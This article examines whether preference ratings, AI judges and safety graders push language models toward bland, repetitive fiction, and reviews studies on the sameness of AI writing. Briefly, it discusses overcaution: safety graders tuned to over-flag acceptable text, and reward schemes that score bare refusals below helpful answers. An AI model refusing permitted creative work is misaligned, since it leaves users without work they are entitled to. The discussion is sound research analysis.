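# Do human ratings, AI judges and safety graders reward bland writing?

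## How are AI models rated, and how could the ratings favour bland writing?

Developers of large language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rely on ratings both to train the models and to compare them. A person or a program scores a response, or reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Many thousands of these judgments shape how a model writes. Users often complain that the prose is bland and that one AI story reads much like the next, and the ratings are one suspected cause. Fiction is a good test case because a request for a story has no single right answer, and someone who asks for ten stories wants them to differ.

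### From base model to assistant

Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text until it predicts the next token well. The result, called a base model, continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with updates up to November 2026, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B gave George W. Bush's name, followed by text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave only the name and the dates of Bush's two terms.

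Post-training is everything that turns the first kind of model into the second. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The model still trains by predicting the next token, but on prompts followed by good responses. OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT recipe, which set the pattern for the field, used roughly 10,000 examples at this stage.

Training on preference ratings comes next, and it works on whole responses. The model writes a complete answer, the answer receives one score, and an algorithm makes answers like it more or less likely. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model that has learned to predict human ratings. The training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximises

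$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $r$ the score and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model as it stood before this stage. The first term is just the average score. The second is a penalty for drifting away from the starting point (KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another), and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same goal without the second model, by learning directly from pairs of answers in which a rater preferred one.

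Since late 2024, labs have added a training stage for problems where a program can check the result, such as mathematics and code. By 2026, the leading models go through many rounds of all these stages. No program can check a short story in that way, so preference ratings probably matter more for fiction. Lambert describes the preference stage as largely about style.

### Who and what does the scoring

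Human raters typically see two responses side by side and mark which is better, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Developers then tend to keep only which response the rater preferred and discard how strongly. Public sites such as Arena rank models by having visitors choose between answers from two unnamed models. The winning answer only has to be better than the one next to it, and both may be poor. Lambert also lists known habits of raters, who give too much weight to the opening of a response and favour long answers, certain kinds of formatting and answers that agree with them.

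Each human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, so developers train a reward model to predict what raters would choose. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra component that outputs one number for a prompt and response together.

An AI judge is a language model that works from written instructions. In one widely copied prompt, from the 2023 evaluation MT-Bench, the judge is told to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to disregard the order and length of the two answers, and to finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Each judgment costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but not very biased, while AI feedback has little noise and more bias. Bias matters more here because averaging thousands of ratings reduces only the noise.

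Some labs now give the judge a checklist written for the particular prompt. Lambert reproduces one for a prompt in which a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. It requires five distinct artefacts, each from a different culture and period. This demands variety only within a single answer, so a model that gave every curator the same five artefacts could pass every item.

Safety graders judge only whether a response breaks a content rule. *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, labels each response violating or non-violating, and its designers built the automated evaluators to miss as few violations as possible. In *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026), three experts labelled a response safe if it refused a harmful request outright, redirected the user to something harmless, gave advice on preventing the risk, or kept to information that the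 rules allow. These labels don't measure quality, so a two-line refusal and an excellent story that stays within the rules get the same label.

A developer can make safety one part of a broader score. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a training reward that rises with helpfulness and falls with the severity of any unsafe content, so a refusal that offers the user nothing else earns less than the full reward. OpenAI reports that GPT-5, trained this way, was substantially more helpful than its predecessor o3 and did better on requests that could serve either good or bad ends. The evidence concerns assistance in general and does not establish how this training affects dark fiction.

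### From choices to scores

A pile of choices between pairs is not yet a ranking. The standard way to get one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and assumes that the probability of a judge preferring $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \succ j) \;=\; \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j} \;=\; \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}, \qquad p_i = e^{r_i}.$$

The numbers $r_i$ are the scores, and only the gap between two scores determines the chance of winning. A gap of 0 means an even chance, a gap of 1 means the higher scorer wins about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means it wins about 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable.

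When the items are responses, developers use this formula to train a reward model. For each pair, training reduces the loss $-\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$, where $r_c$ is the score of the chosen response, $r_r$ is the score of the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss shrinks as $r_c - r_r$ grows. When the items are whole models, the same formula produces a leaderboard. For example, *DSArena* (2026) uses it to rank models by users' choices between data analyses, with an extra term to correct for users' preference for one position on the screen. In both cases, the basic input is a record of which response won each comparison, and this record doesn't include how closely a model's response resembles its other responses.

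### Three meanings of "bland"

People use "bland" for at least three different faults. A single text may have predictable wording or ideas. Researchers gauge this by the probability that a language model assigns to the text, and they call a high-probability text "typical". A collection may be bland because its texts resemble one another, even if each would seem fresh on its own. Readers also call a story bland when it leaves out death, cruelty, sex or anything else that might upset someone.

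These can easily occur separately. A model could write ten stories with different plots, all in stock phrases, or write the same startling story ten times. A serial-killer thriller can be grisly and still consist of clichés.

Whether sameness is a fault depends on the task. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, sorts research on output variation by the task's purpose. Someone who asks for the capital of France wants the same answer every time, and a developer wants a model to keep to its safety rules however a user phrases the request. In creative writing, sameness is a failure, and in the portrayal of social groups it amounts to erasure and stereotyping. Developers train one model for all of these purposes, and Dhingra argues that making a model safer can reduce its creative variety. The paper organises other people's findings, so it gives a reason to look for this effect but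 doesn't measure it.

Human raters could reward predictable text if people prefer what is easy to read, a tendency known as typicality bias. A reward model trained on their choices would then learn the same preference. An AI judge might also favour predictable text, because it was first trained to learn which text is probable. Safety graders have no obvious reason to reward stock phrasing, but they could reward writing that avoids dark material. This risk is greater where designers tune them to miss fewer violations, because they then usually flag more acceptable text by mistake. Human raters and AI judges could also reward avoiding dark material if their instructions mention harm.

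Sameness across many texts is harder to attribute to any of the four scorers, because each normally rates one response or compares two. Even when both responses in a pair come from the same model, as often happens in training data, the rater can record which is better or call it a tie, but cannot record that the two are too similar.

### What a single score leaves out

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, makes this the centre of an essay on creative benchmarks, *Towards Benchmarking LLM Diversity & Creativity*. Existing benchmarks, Branwen argues, "consider datapoints in isolation", and so they neither measure nor punish mode collapse, the tendency of a model to keep producing the same few outputs. (Diversity collapse is another name for it, when it means a large fall in variety after training.)

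Suppose two models each receive the prompt "Write a short story" ten times. Model A writes nearly the same good story every time and averages 8 out of 10. Model B writes ten different stories and averages 7. A ranks first by average score. It also ranks first by pairwise choices, winning about 73% of comparisons if raters' choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with 8 and 7 as the scores. If all twenty stories follow the rules, a safety grader rates the two models equally. These results would be the same even if A's ten stories were identical word for word.

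Training on such scores goes further than ranking, because it can push a model to repeat itself. If B's stories scored 9, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 5, B could raise its average from 7 to 9, and overtake A, by writing its best story ten times. An average can't exceed the highest score in it, so whenever scores differ, a model can get the highest average by repeating its best story. The penalty for drifting from the starting model works against this, because a model that writes a single story differs greatly from a starting model that wrote varied ones. How much variety remains depends on $\beta$ and on the size of the differences in score. If all ten of B's stories had scored 7, repeating one would not change the average.

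The argument explains why responses are alike better than it explains why they are predictable. Scoring each response on its own rewards a model for repeating whichever story scores highest, even if that story is strange. The story would be familiar only if the scorers also preferred familiar text. Branwen believes they do, and says that ordinary people who rate poems prefer the tuned models' output because of the collapse. That is a separate claim about taste and needs its own evidence. The essay discusses models of 2024 and reports no experiment.

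The score correctly predicts that a reader who asks for one story and never comes back is better off with A. Readers lose out when they ask repeatedly, or when millions of people receive the same plot. In a companion note, *Generative AI mode collapse*, Branwen suggests that the problem persists because tuning visibly improves the default output, while the lost diversity "can only be seen corpus-wide".

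In interviews for *Beyond One Output* (2026), practitioners who build things with AI models said that a single output can give a misleading impression of a model, and that they try to look at many. One had recruited her husband and a graduate student to run prompts by hand hundreds of times. The practitioners wanted consistency for factual tasks, and gave creative writing as their example of work that benefits from diverse outputs.

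### Measuring the variety of a set

Branwen's remedy is to score outputs together. One suggested test counts how many words a model can free-associate before it repeats one. A more general tool is the embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The similarity of two embeddings is usually their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The distance between them is 1 minus their similarity.

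The simplest measure of output diversity is then the average distance over all pairs in a set of $n$ texts:

$$\frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} d_{ij}.$$

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) measures similarity instead of distance, and separates repetition within one model from similarity between models. Responses from different models to the same open-ended prompts had average similarities of 71% to 82%, equivalent to distances of 0.18 to 0.29.

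The other basic measure is the Vendi Score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, where researchers count the "effective number" of species in a population. Put the similarities of all pairs into an $n \times n$ table $K$, with 1s on the diagonal, and let $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ be the eigenvalues of $K/n$. These add up to 1 and behave roughly like the shares of the set that belong to each distinct kind of text. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

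$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big).$$

It runs from 1, when all the texts are alike, to $n$, when they have nothing in common.

Suppose a set has three stories, two identical ones about a lighthouse keeper and an unrelated one about a tax audit. The pairwise distances are 0, 1 and 1, so their average is 0.67. The eigenvalues of $K/3$ are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their entropy is $\tfrac{2}{3}\log\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3}\log 3 \approx 0.637$, and the exponential of that is the Vendi Score, 1.89. The set holds slightly fewer than two effective stories because the lighthouse story appears twice and the tax story only once.

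| Set of three stories | Average distance | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 0 | 1 |
| Two identical, one unrelated | 0.67 | 1.89 |
| Two near-copies (similarity 0.9), one loosely related to both (0.2) | 0.57 | 2.12 |
| All unrelated | 1 | 3 |

The two middle rows show that the measures can differ on which of two sets is more varied. Average distance drops because the audit story is closer to the others, while the Vendi Score rises because the lighthouse stories are no longer exact copies.

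Average distance also rises more slowly as variety grows, a weakness that Friedman and Dieng point out. If eight stories go from two groups of identical copies to four groups, and then to eight different stories, the Vendi Score doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8, while average distance rises from 0.57 to 0.86 to 1.

Suppose that any two of model A's stories above have a similarity of 0.95, and any two of model B's have a similarity of 0.2. A's stories then have an average distance of 0.05 and a Vendi Score of 1.3, while B's have an average distance of 0.8 and a Vendi Score of 8.8. Both measures show a very large difference between the models, which the quality ratings left out.

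Neither number is fully reliable. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 21 such measures ranked collections of 10,000 items by diversity. The collections varied in the number of topics, how evenly the items were spread over the topics, and how far apart the topics were. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi Score's average rank correlation with the true order was 0.77, against 0.88 for the best measure, a graph-based one. Average distance, the most popular measure, did noticeably worse, and Su and colleagues advise against using it. The results also shifted with the choice of embedding model, and an embedding built to capture style did not detect differences in meaning. The exact ordering of the measures may not hold for sets of ten short stories, which are very different from collections of 10,000 encyclopaedia sentences, but a claim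 that one model is "more diverse" than another still depends on which differences the embedding captures.

Varied answers are not necessarily good ones, and Friedman and Dieng say the Vendi Score should be used with a measure of quality. A model that answered ten requests for a story with a recipe, a bus timetable, a legal notice and seven other unrelated documents would get a higher Vendi Score than both A and B.

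## Are stories written by AI more alike than stories written by people?

On current evidence, stories written by AI are more alike than stories written by people, though the size of the gap depends heavily on how researchers measure it. People given the same prompt also write somewhat similar stories, so high similarity among AI stories means little without a comparison to human stories written from the same prompts. Few studies have made that comparison.

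### People and models on the same prompts

Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users post story ideas and others reply with stories. For each prompt, they kept two human stories of 200 to 300 words, each with at least 100 upvotes. The two were posted within 15 minutes of each other, which made it less likely that one writer had read the other's story first. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt. Four were large models from early 2026 (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5), three were mid-sized models with downloadable weights, and three were versions of one small model, OLMo 3 7B, from successive stages of post-training.

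Rating how alike two stories are on a scale from 1 to 10 is hard, so Thennal D K and Hatzel gave annotators an easier task. Annotators read a reference story and two candidates, all for the same prompt, and chose the candidate whose narrative was closer to the reference. Annotators in India and Nigeria judged 100 triplets, with two people on each, and the two agreed 86% of the time.

| Reference story | Candidates | Annotators' choice | Triplets |
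|---|---|---|---|
| By a model | Same model or a person | Same model, 100% | 7 |
| By a model | Another model or a person | Other model, 91% | 28 |
| By a model | Same model or another model | Same model, 89% | 18 |
| By a person | Another person or a model | Model, 73% | 11 |

Some of these rows are based on very few triplets, so the researchers automated the task and ran it on 53,240. GPT-5 broke each story down into abstract themes, actions and outcomes, and the closer candidate was the one whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the reference's. This method agreed with the human annotators 82% of the time. For nearly all the large and mid-sized models, a second story by the same model was closer to the reference than the other candidate was in 80% to 90% of triplets (73.9% for Kimi K2.5). When a person wrote the reference, a second human story was closer only 30.8% of the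 time. If the source of a story made no difference, both figures would be 50%.

A human story is usually closer to a model's story than to another person's, and the nearest neighbour of nearly every story, human or not, is a model's story. Thennal D K and Hatzel suggest that large models converge on a generic "mean" narrative. In a simplified picture, each story is a point, with the models' stories bunched at the centre and the human stories scattered around them at a distance of 1. Two human stories in unrelated directions from the centre are then about $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, while each is only 1 away from the models' stories.

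The 30.8% therefore also depends on which models are in the pool, so it does not measure human variety in itself. In a separate run, GPT-5 judged the triplets directly and the researchers kept only its most confident verdicts. For the same human stories, the human figure was 6.8% against the four large models and 50% against the three OLMo 7B versions, whose stories were altogether unlike the human ones.

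In the triplets that compared a different model with a person, annotators still chose the model 91% of the time. This largely answers the objection that it is unfair to compare one model with itself and one person with another, since a single person asked twice might also repeat themselves. A more serious limitation is that the sample consists of very short, popular stories by amateurs. The gap might be larger or smaller for novelists or for longer fiction.

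### One hundred queries and 25 models

*Artificial Hivemind* covers a much wider range of requests, without human answers to compare. Its researchers took 100 open-ended queries from real conversations with chatbots and had 25 models answer each one 50 times. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's 50 responses to a query was above 0.8. (The project also gathered human ratings of responses, which concern how well reward models match people's tastes.)

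Different models also gave similar responses, which in one instance were identical character for character. To measure this overlap, the researchers pooled all 1,250 responses to a query, picked the 50 most similar to one another, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. It would have been 1 if each model's responses had been similar only to its own.

One of the study's examples was a request for a metaphor about time. According to the original 2025 text, the responses "form just two primary clusters", one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. The text showed the clusters in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings.

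In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 mostly newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which gave 750 responses. The original researchers also gave them 2,150 responses from 43 models with downloadable weights. A language model, Claude Fable 5, read almost every response and recorded what each one compared time to. Some responses offer several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

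| Time compared to | Newer models (750 responses) | Original researchers' data (2,150 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | 1.3% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver or tapestry | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The two-cluster description was wrong. One metaphor dominates, followed by many less common ones, such as fire, trains, glaciers and candles. The weaver is one of the less common ones, even in the original researchers' data. The plot was misleading because its two dimensions captured only 18% to 19% of the variation in the embeddings. Clustering algorithms that used many more dimensions found between 4 and 44 groups in the same data, depending on the method, although they could find exactly two at deliberately coarse settings.

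The models still don't look varied. The tail comes mostly from responses that offer a menu of metaphors, and five of the 15 models wrote all of those menus. Among the 617 responses that committed to a single metaphor, 85.1% chose the river. Schaeffer and colleagues also computed an effective number of metaphors by taking the exponential of entropy, as the Vendi Score does, but over each metaphor's share. It was 6.23 with the menus included and 1.86 without them, so the responses to this one prompt look more alike when the menus are excluded.

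However, the prompt was about time, a topic that made similar responses more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues tried eleven other topics, which they had chosen in advance, and responses about time were among the least varied. The most common idea accounted for 68% of responses about time, compared with roughly 23% or 24% for nature, food, hope, silence and beauty.

It is also unclear whether the models' preference for river metaphors shows that they write more alike than people do. The comparison between time and a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and people asked for a metaphor about time might well choose it too. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small crowdsourced pilot to check, but left out the results because they suspected that AI had written most of the submissions.

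### How similar should two answers be?

The same gap affects the 0.8 threshold. The original study compared its similarities only with those between responses to *different* prompts, which have a median of about 0.11. Two answers to the same prompt can easily exceed that, whoever wrote them, because they share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format.

Schaeffer and colleagues built a stricter baseline from the original researchers' data by measuring the similarity between responses that answered the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. They found these pairs by clustering embeddings on 50 prompts and by using a language model's labels on 15 of them. The median similarity was 0.72 for pairs found by clustering and 0.70 for pairs found by labels, and 32% and 20% of the pairs, respectively, exceeded the original study's threshold of 0.8. Many pairs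 above that threshold could therefore express quite different ideas.

Same-prompt pairs still exceeded 0.8 more often than different-idea pairs. *Artificial Hivemind* reported that 61.2% of same-prompt pairs did so, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs by the first method and 3.1 times by the second. The main measurement also replicates. On the twelve metaphor topics, responses from the same newer model had an average similarity of 0.805, so there is no sign that a further year of development had fixed the problem.

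I would put less weight on the exact ratios, because both sides of the comparison have problems.

The stricter reference comes from models' answers, so any phrasing habits the models share will raise it. Different ideas from different people might be less similar. If so, the reanalysis understates how alike the models' answers are. Cosine similarity is also an imprecise measure here, since it scores a pair of responses with the same idea above a pair with different ideas only about 73% of the time.

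The count of 8 models among the 50 most similar responses has no proper reference point either. If the models were indistinguishable and the 50 responses were a random draw from the 1,250, the expected count would be

$$25\left(1 - \binom{1200}{50}\Big/\binom{1250}{50}\right) \approx 21.9.$$

The observed score of 8 is between 1 (complete separation) and about 22 (complete mixing), and is closer to separation, but nobody knows what 25 human writers would score.

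For stories, Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, estimated how much closer a shared prompt brings different models. The data were 51,240 stories by five recent models, coded for 213 features of plot, character, chronology and so on. Let $D_{\text{same}}$ be the average distance between two models' stories for the same prompt, and $D_{\text{matched}}$ the average distance when the second story answers a different prompt on a similar subject. Then

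$$\frac{D_{\text{matched}} - D_{\text{same}}}{D_{\text{matched}}} = 0.409,$$

so stories for the same prompt were about 41% closer. Sedaghat Payam describes this as convergence between models, but human writers would presumably also produce closer stories from one prompt than from two, and the study did not compare them. It did try leaving out the features most related to each prompt, and the result barely moved, to 0.406. That check removed only about two of the 213 features per prompt, too few to separate the prompt's influence from the models' shared habits.

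*The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) does include human answers, but to general chat prompts rather than requests for stories. It used 390 prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a public dataset in which volunteers had written about three answers to each prompt. Each of 23 models with downloadable weights answered every prompt 50 times. The average similarity was 0.857 between two answers from the same model, 0.750 between two from different models, and 0.657 between two from different people.

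The fairest of these comparisons, between different models and different people, shows a gap of 0.093. The gap appeared in 12 of the 13 languages and reversed in Basque. Length may explain part of it, since the models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones. When Davey and colleagues cut every answer to 500 characters, the gap between same-model and human answers hardly shrank, but they did not report that check for different models. Even so, this result and the Reddit triplets agree in direction, though their tasks and measures were very different.

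A revision of *Artificial Hivemind* dated October 6, 2026, the month after the reanalysis, describes "two visually prominent regions" in the time metaphors, with the river as the main one and the weaver as secondary. An appendix still refers to a river/weaver "dichotomy". The revision also acknowledges that responses to different prompts are "not a matched baseline", and it softens the earlier claim that the remedy has to come from training. These changes don't affect the paper's similarity measurements.

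### Elara and Elias

Stories written by AI repeat certain character names, a kind of sameness that readers can spot without an embedding. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected 44,782 stories with 88,919 named characters from 20 models, in four languages and under several methods of choosing names. Some names, including Elara and Elias, recurred across models and prompts.

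Their measure is the probability that two characters drawn at random from a group of stories share a first name. If name $i$ occurs $c_i$ times among $N$ characters, this is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

With ordinary prompts, the average chance that two characters shared a name was 7.3%, about the same as if a model chose evenly from only 14 names. Ten such stories with one named character each make 45 pairs of characters, of which about three would share a name on average. Some repetition is normal, since parents and novelists have favourite names too. But earlier work that Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite found that certain names appear orders of magnitude more often in models' fiction than in human text.

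### Settings, prompts and banned names

If models can write other stories but don't, a user might be able to draw them out by changing the sampling settings. The most familiar setting is temperature, which makes a model more likely to pick less probable tokens when raised. Another, top-p, limits how far down the list of probable tokens the model may go. Thennal D K and Hatzel tested both on the three versions of OLMo 3 7B. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 lowered the self-similarity of the version trained only with SFT from 99.2% to 76.9%. It had little effect on the versions that had also gone through DPO or reinforcement learning, and top-p made no consistent difference to any of them. They did not run this test on the large models.

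They did test the large models with negative prompting. The models in each group took turns, and each received all the group's earlier stories and an instruction to write something as different as possible. Self-similarity fell, but the models' stories remained much closer to one another than to human stories. This is discouraging, but a triplet records only which story is closer, not by how much, so the instruction could have spread the models' stories out somewhat without making them as scattered as the human ones. For this test, the researchers also relied on their weakest automated judge, which agreed with people 77% of the time.

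Schaeffer and colleagues had more success when they reworded the request for a metaphor. One version told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, and another asked it to work out what most language models would write and then do something else. All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied. With the strongest rewording, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the responses that the labelling model could classify.

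Rewording the prompts did make the favourite answer less dominant, but there is less evidence that it produced new ideas. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, a change that could easily be chance. The share of responses that the labelling model could not classify also roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%, which makes the count harder to trust. The researchers also did not check whether the reworded prompts produced good metaphors.

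The original text of *Artificial Hivemind* tested one alternative sampling method, min-p, found that the outputs were still alike, and concluded that developers would need to change training. Schaeffer and colleagues' result weakens that conclusion. They point out that min-p had never been shown to increase variety, so its failure reveals little about other methods. However, a prompt that works for a one-line metaphor may do much less for the plot of a story.

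When Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave the models a list of forbidden names, the models overused other names instead, and the share of names found in civil registries fell by more than half. Keeping count of the names used in earlier stories worked far better, cutting the chance of a shared name from 7.3% to 0.4%. The model first wrote the story with placeholders for the names and then proposed several sets of names, and a program favoured the sets that had seldom appeared before. This method relies on names being easy to extract and compare, which plots are not. The researchers leave variety beyond names as an open problem.

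### When people write with AI

Most fiction that involves AI probably also involves a person, who could add back the variety that the model lacks. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with an older model, GPT-4. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One randomly chosen group worked alone, another could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, without knowing that some writers had been offered AI ideas.

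| Change compared with writers working alone | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0–100 scale) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

"Usefulness" meant that the story suited its audience and could be developed into a published book. The gains went mainly to the less creative writers, while the most creative gained almost nothing. Doshi and Hauser had measured creativity beforehand by asking writers for ten words as different from one another as possible. With five ideas available, the ratings of the less creative writers' stories rose by 10.7% for novelty, 11.5% for usefulness and as much as 26.6% for how well written they were.

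The increases in similarity equal 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among the unaided stories, which spanned only 8.1 points on a scale of 100. Similarity probably rose because writers stayed close to the AI's idea. Their stories were about 5% more similar to that idea than the unaided stories were.

Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI while the range of stories shrinks. Yet novelty scores rose when writers used AI. A plot that GPT-4 has suggested to many writers can still seem fresh to a rater who sees it once, so training on these scores would have favoured the stories that made the collection narrower.

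Later studies mostly agree with the experiment on eight-sentence stories, which used a 2023 model and would be weak evidence for a general claim on its own. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies of people doing creative work with AI, and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety across users. A conference paper on the same analysis, *Generative AI makes creative output more homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of $d = 0.334$, or about a third of a standard deviation. If the similarity scores follow a bell curve, the average piece of work made with AI is more similar to its peers than about 63% of the work made without it.

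The effect was stronger when the task limited people to a particular subject than when it gave them almost complete freedom. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that the effect extends to real-world settings and may persist after people stop using the AI.

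## Do human raters prefer familiar text?

Human raters seem to have a modest preference for predictable text when they judge an assistant's everyday answers. There is little evidence about fiction, and it is mixed. If raters do favour familiar fiction, training on their ratings would tend to make stories predictable as well as alike.

### The typicality bias hypothesis

In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trace diversity collapse to the people who rate responses, who they argue systematically favour conventional text. They argue that this bias could reduce variety even if the reward model and the training were perfect. Earlier explanations often blamed the training algorithm or a poor reward model. The paper, named after the prompting method they propose as a remedy, appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. Other researchers now cite the bias as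 an established cause. Mozo Quesada and colleagues, for example, list it as a root cause of collapse in their work on character names.

The hypothesis draws on several findings from psychology. The mere-exposure effect is that people come to like things they have met often. The availability heuristic is that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily it comes to mind. Research on processing fluency suggests that text that is easy to take in also seems truer and better. Zhang and colleagues add schema congruity theory, which predicts that people look less critically at information that fits what they already believe.

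These findings make the bias plausible, but they don't show how large it is in ratings of AI text. They also concern how familiar text is to a person, not how probable it is under a language model. Zhang and colleagues connect the two by pointing out that a base model has learned from an enormous amount of human text. The match is bound to be rough, since a rater may never have seen a phrase that is common on the web.

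### What 6,874 matched pairs showed

The main test used existing ratings from *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), for which about 200 annotators in the United States scored 37,120 responses from an Nvidia model. They rated each response separately, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity.

Zhang and colleagues took correctness as the measure of true quality and helpfulness as the measure of what raters liked. They found 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and checked whether the more typical response tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. Their measure of typicality, $\ell$, was the average log probability per token under a base model. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry formula:

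$$P(i \text{ rated more helpful than } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\ell_i - \ell_j)}}.$$

The typicality weight $\alpha$ would be 0 if typicality made no difference, and a positive value means raters favoured the more typical response. The researchers also fitted the formula to all 28,283 available pairs, with an adjustment for differences in correctness.

| Pairs | Base model | Typicality weight α | Chance of winning for a response one standard deviation more typical than its rival |
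|---|---|---|---|
| 6,874 with equal correctness | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.57 | 59% |
| 6,874 with equal correctness | GLM 4.5 | 0.65 | 60% |
| All 28,283, adjusted | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.46 | 64% |
| All 28,283, adjusted | GLM 4.5 | 0.49 | 65% |

The result is far too strong to be chance, but the effect is moderate. Even with a gap of one standard deviation, the less typical response still won about 40% of the matched pairs. (The last column rises in the larger set although the weight falls, because two responses there typically differed about twice as much in typicality.)

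It is less clear that the weight measures a preference for familiar text, because equally correct responses can differ in quality. Under the guidelines of a successor dataset, *HelpSteer2* (2024), a response earns the top mark for correctness if it does everything the prompt asked and contains nothing false or misleading, so a dull story and a brilliant one could both earn it.

Coherence is a particular problem because raters who simply preferred clear writing to muddled writing could produce a positive weight on typicality. Wang and colleagues define coherence as consistency and clarity of expression, and in their data it has a correlation of 0.63 with helpfulness. To measure coherence automatically in a different set of responses, they used how predictable the text was to a base model, which is essentially how Zhang and colleagues measure typicality. HelpSteer includes a coherence rating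 for every response, so a regression could control for it, but the regressions Zhang and colleagues report adjust only for correctness.

Length may contribute too. The opening tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, so short texts tend to look less typical per token. HelpSteer's raters gave slightly higher helpfulness ratings to wordier responses, with a correlation of 0.26. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) report in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that a model's one-word story, "Silence", looked very unpredictable until they scored it with the prompt in front. Scoring each response with its prompt, as the formula of Zhang and colleagues implies, should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

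HelpSteer also contains little that resembles fiction. Its designers gave extra weight to rewriting, summarising, classifying, extracting information and answering questions from a supplied text. The categories most likely to include stories, "generation" and "brainstorming", each made up about a tenth of the prompts, and the average response was only about 500 characters long. An unexpected word is often a mistake in a summary, so raters who penalise it there might still welcome it in a poem.

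### Other preference data

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in four more datasets. Most of these have no separate correctness rating, so the team counted how often the preferred response was also the one to which a base model gave a higher probability. Across five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset, the share ranged from 51.6% to 61.7%, where 50% would mean no relationship.

Only two of the four datasets rely on human ratings alone. In those, the preferred response was the more probable one in 56.2% to 60.8% of pairs for HelpSteer2 and 51.6% to 56.4% for a set of summaries. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest figure could be due to chance. The other two datasets are not good evidence about human taste, because GPT-4 supplied the judgments in UltraFeedback and Skywork mixes human and automated ones. These counts also don't control for quality,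 so the preferred responses may have been more probable because they were better.

The closest thing to an independent check came before the hypothesis. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied whether preference training makes preferred responses more probable. They first measured how often various models already gave the preferred response the higher probability. The table shows the results for the seven base models they tested, all from 2024 or earlier.

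| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Preferred response more probable per token | Preferred response more probable as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (test set) | Crowdworkers | 49.9–52.9% | 45.5–46.5% |
| AlpacaFarm | Several human raters per pair | 49.8–53.6% | 40.2–42.1% |
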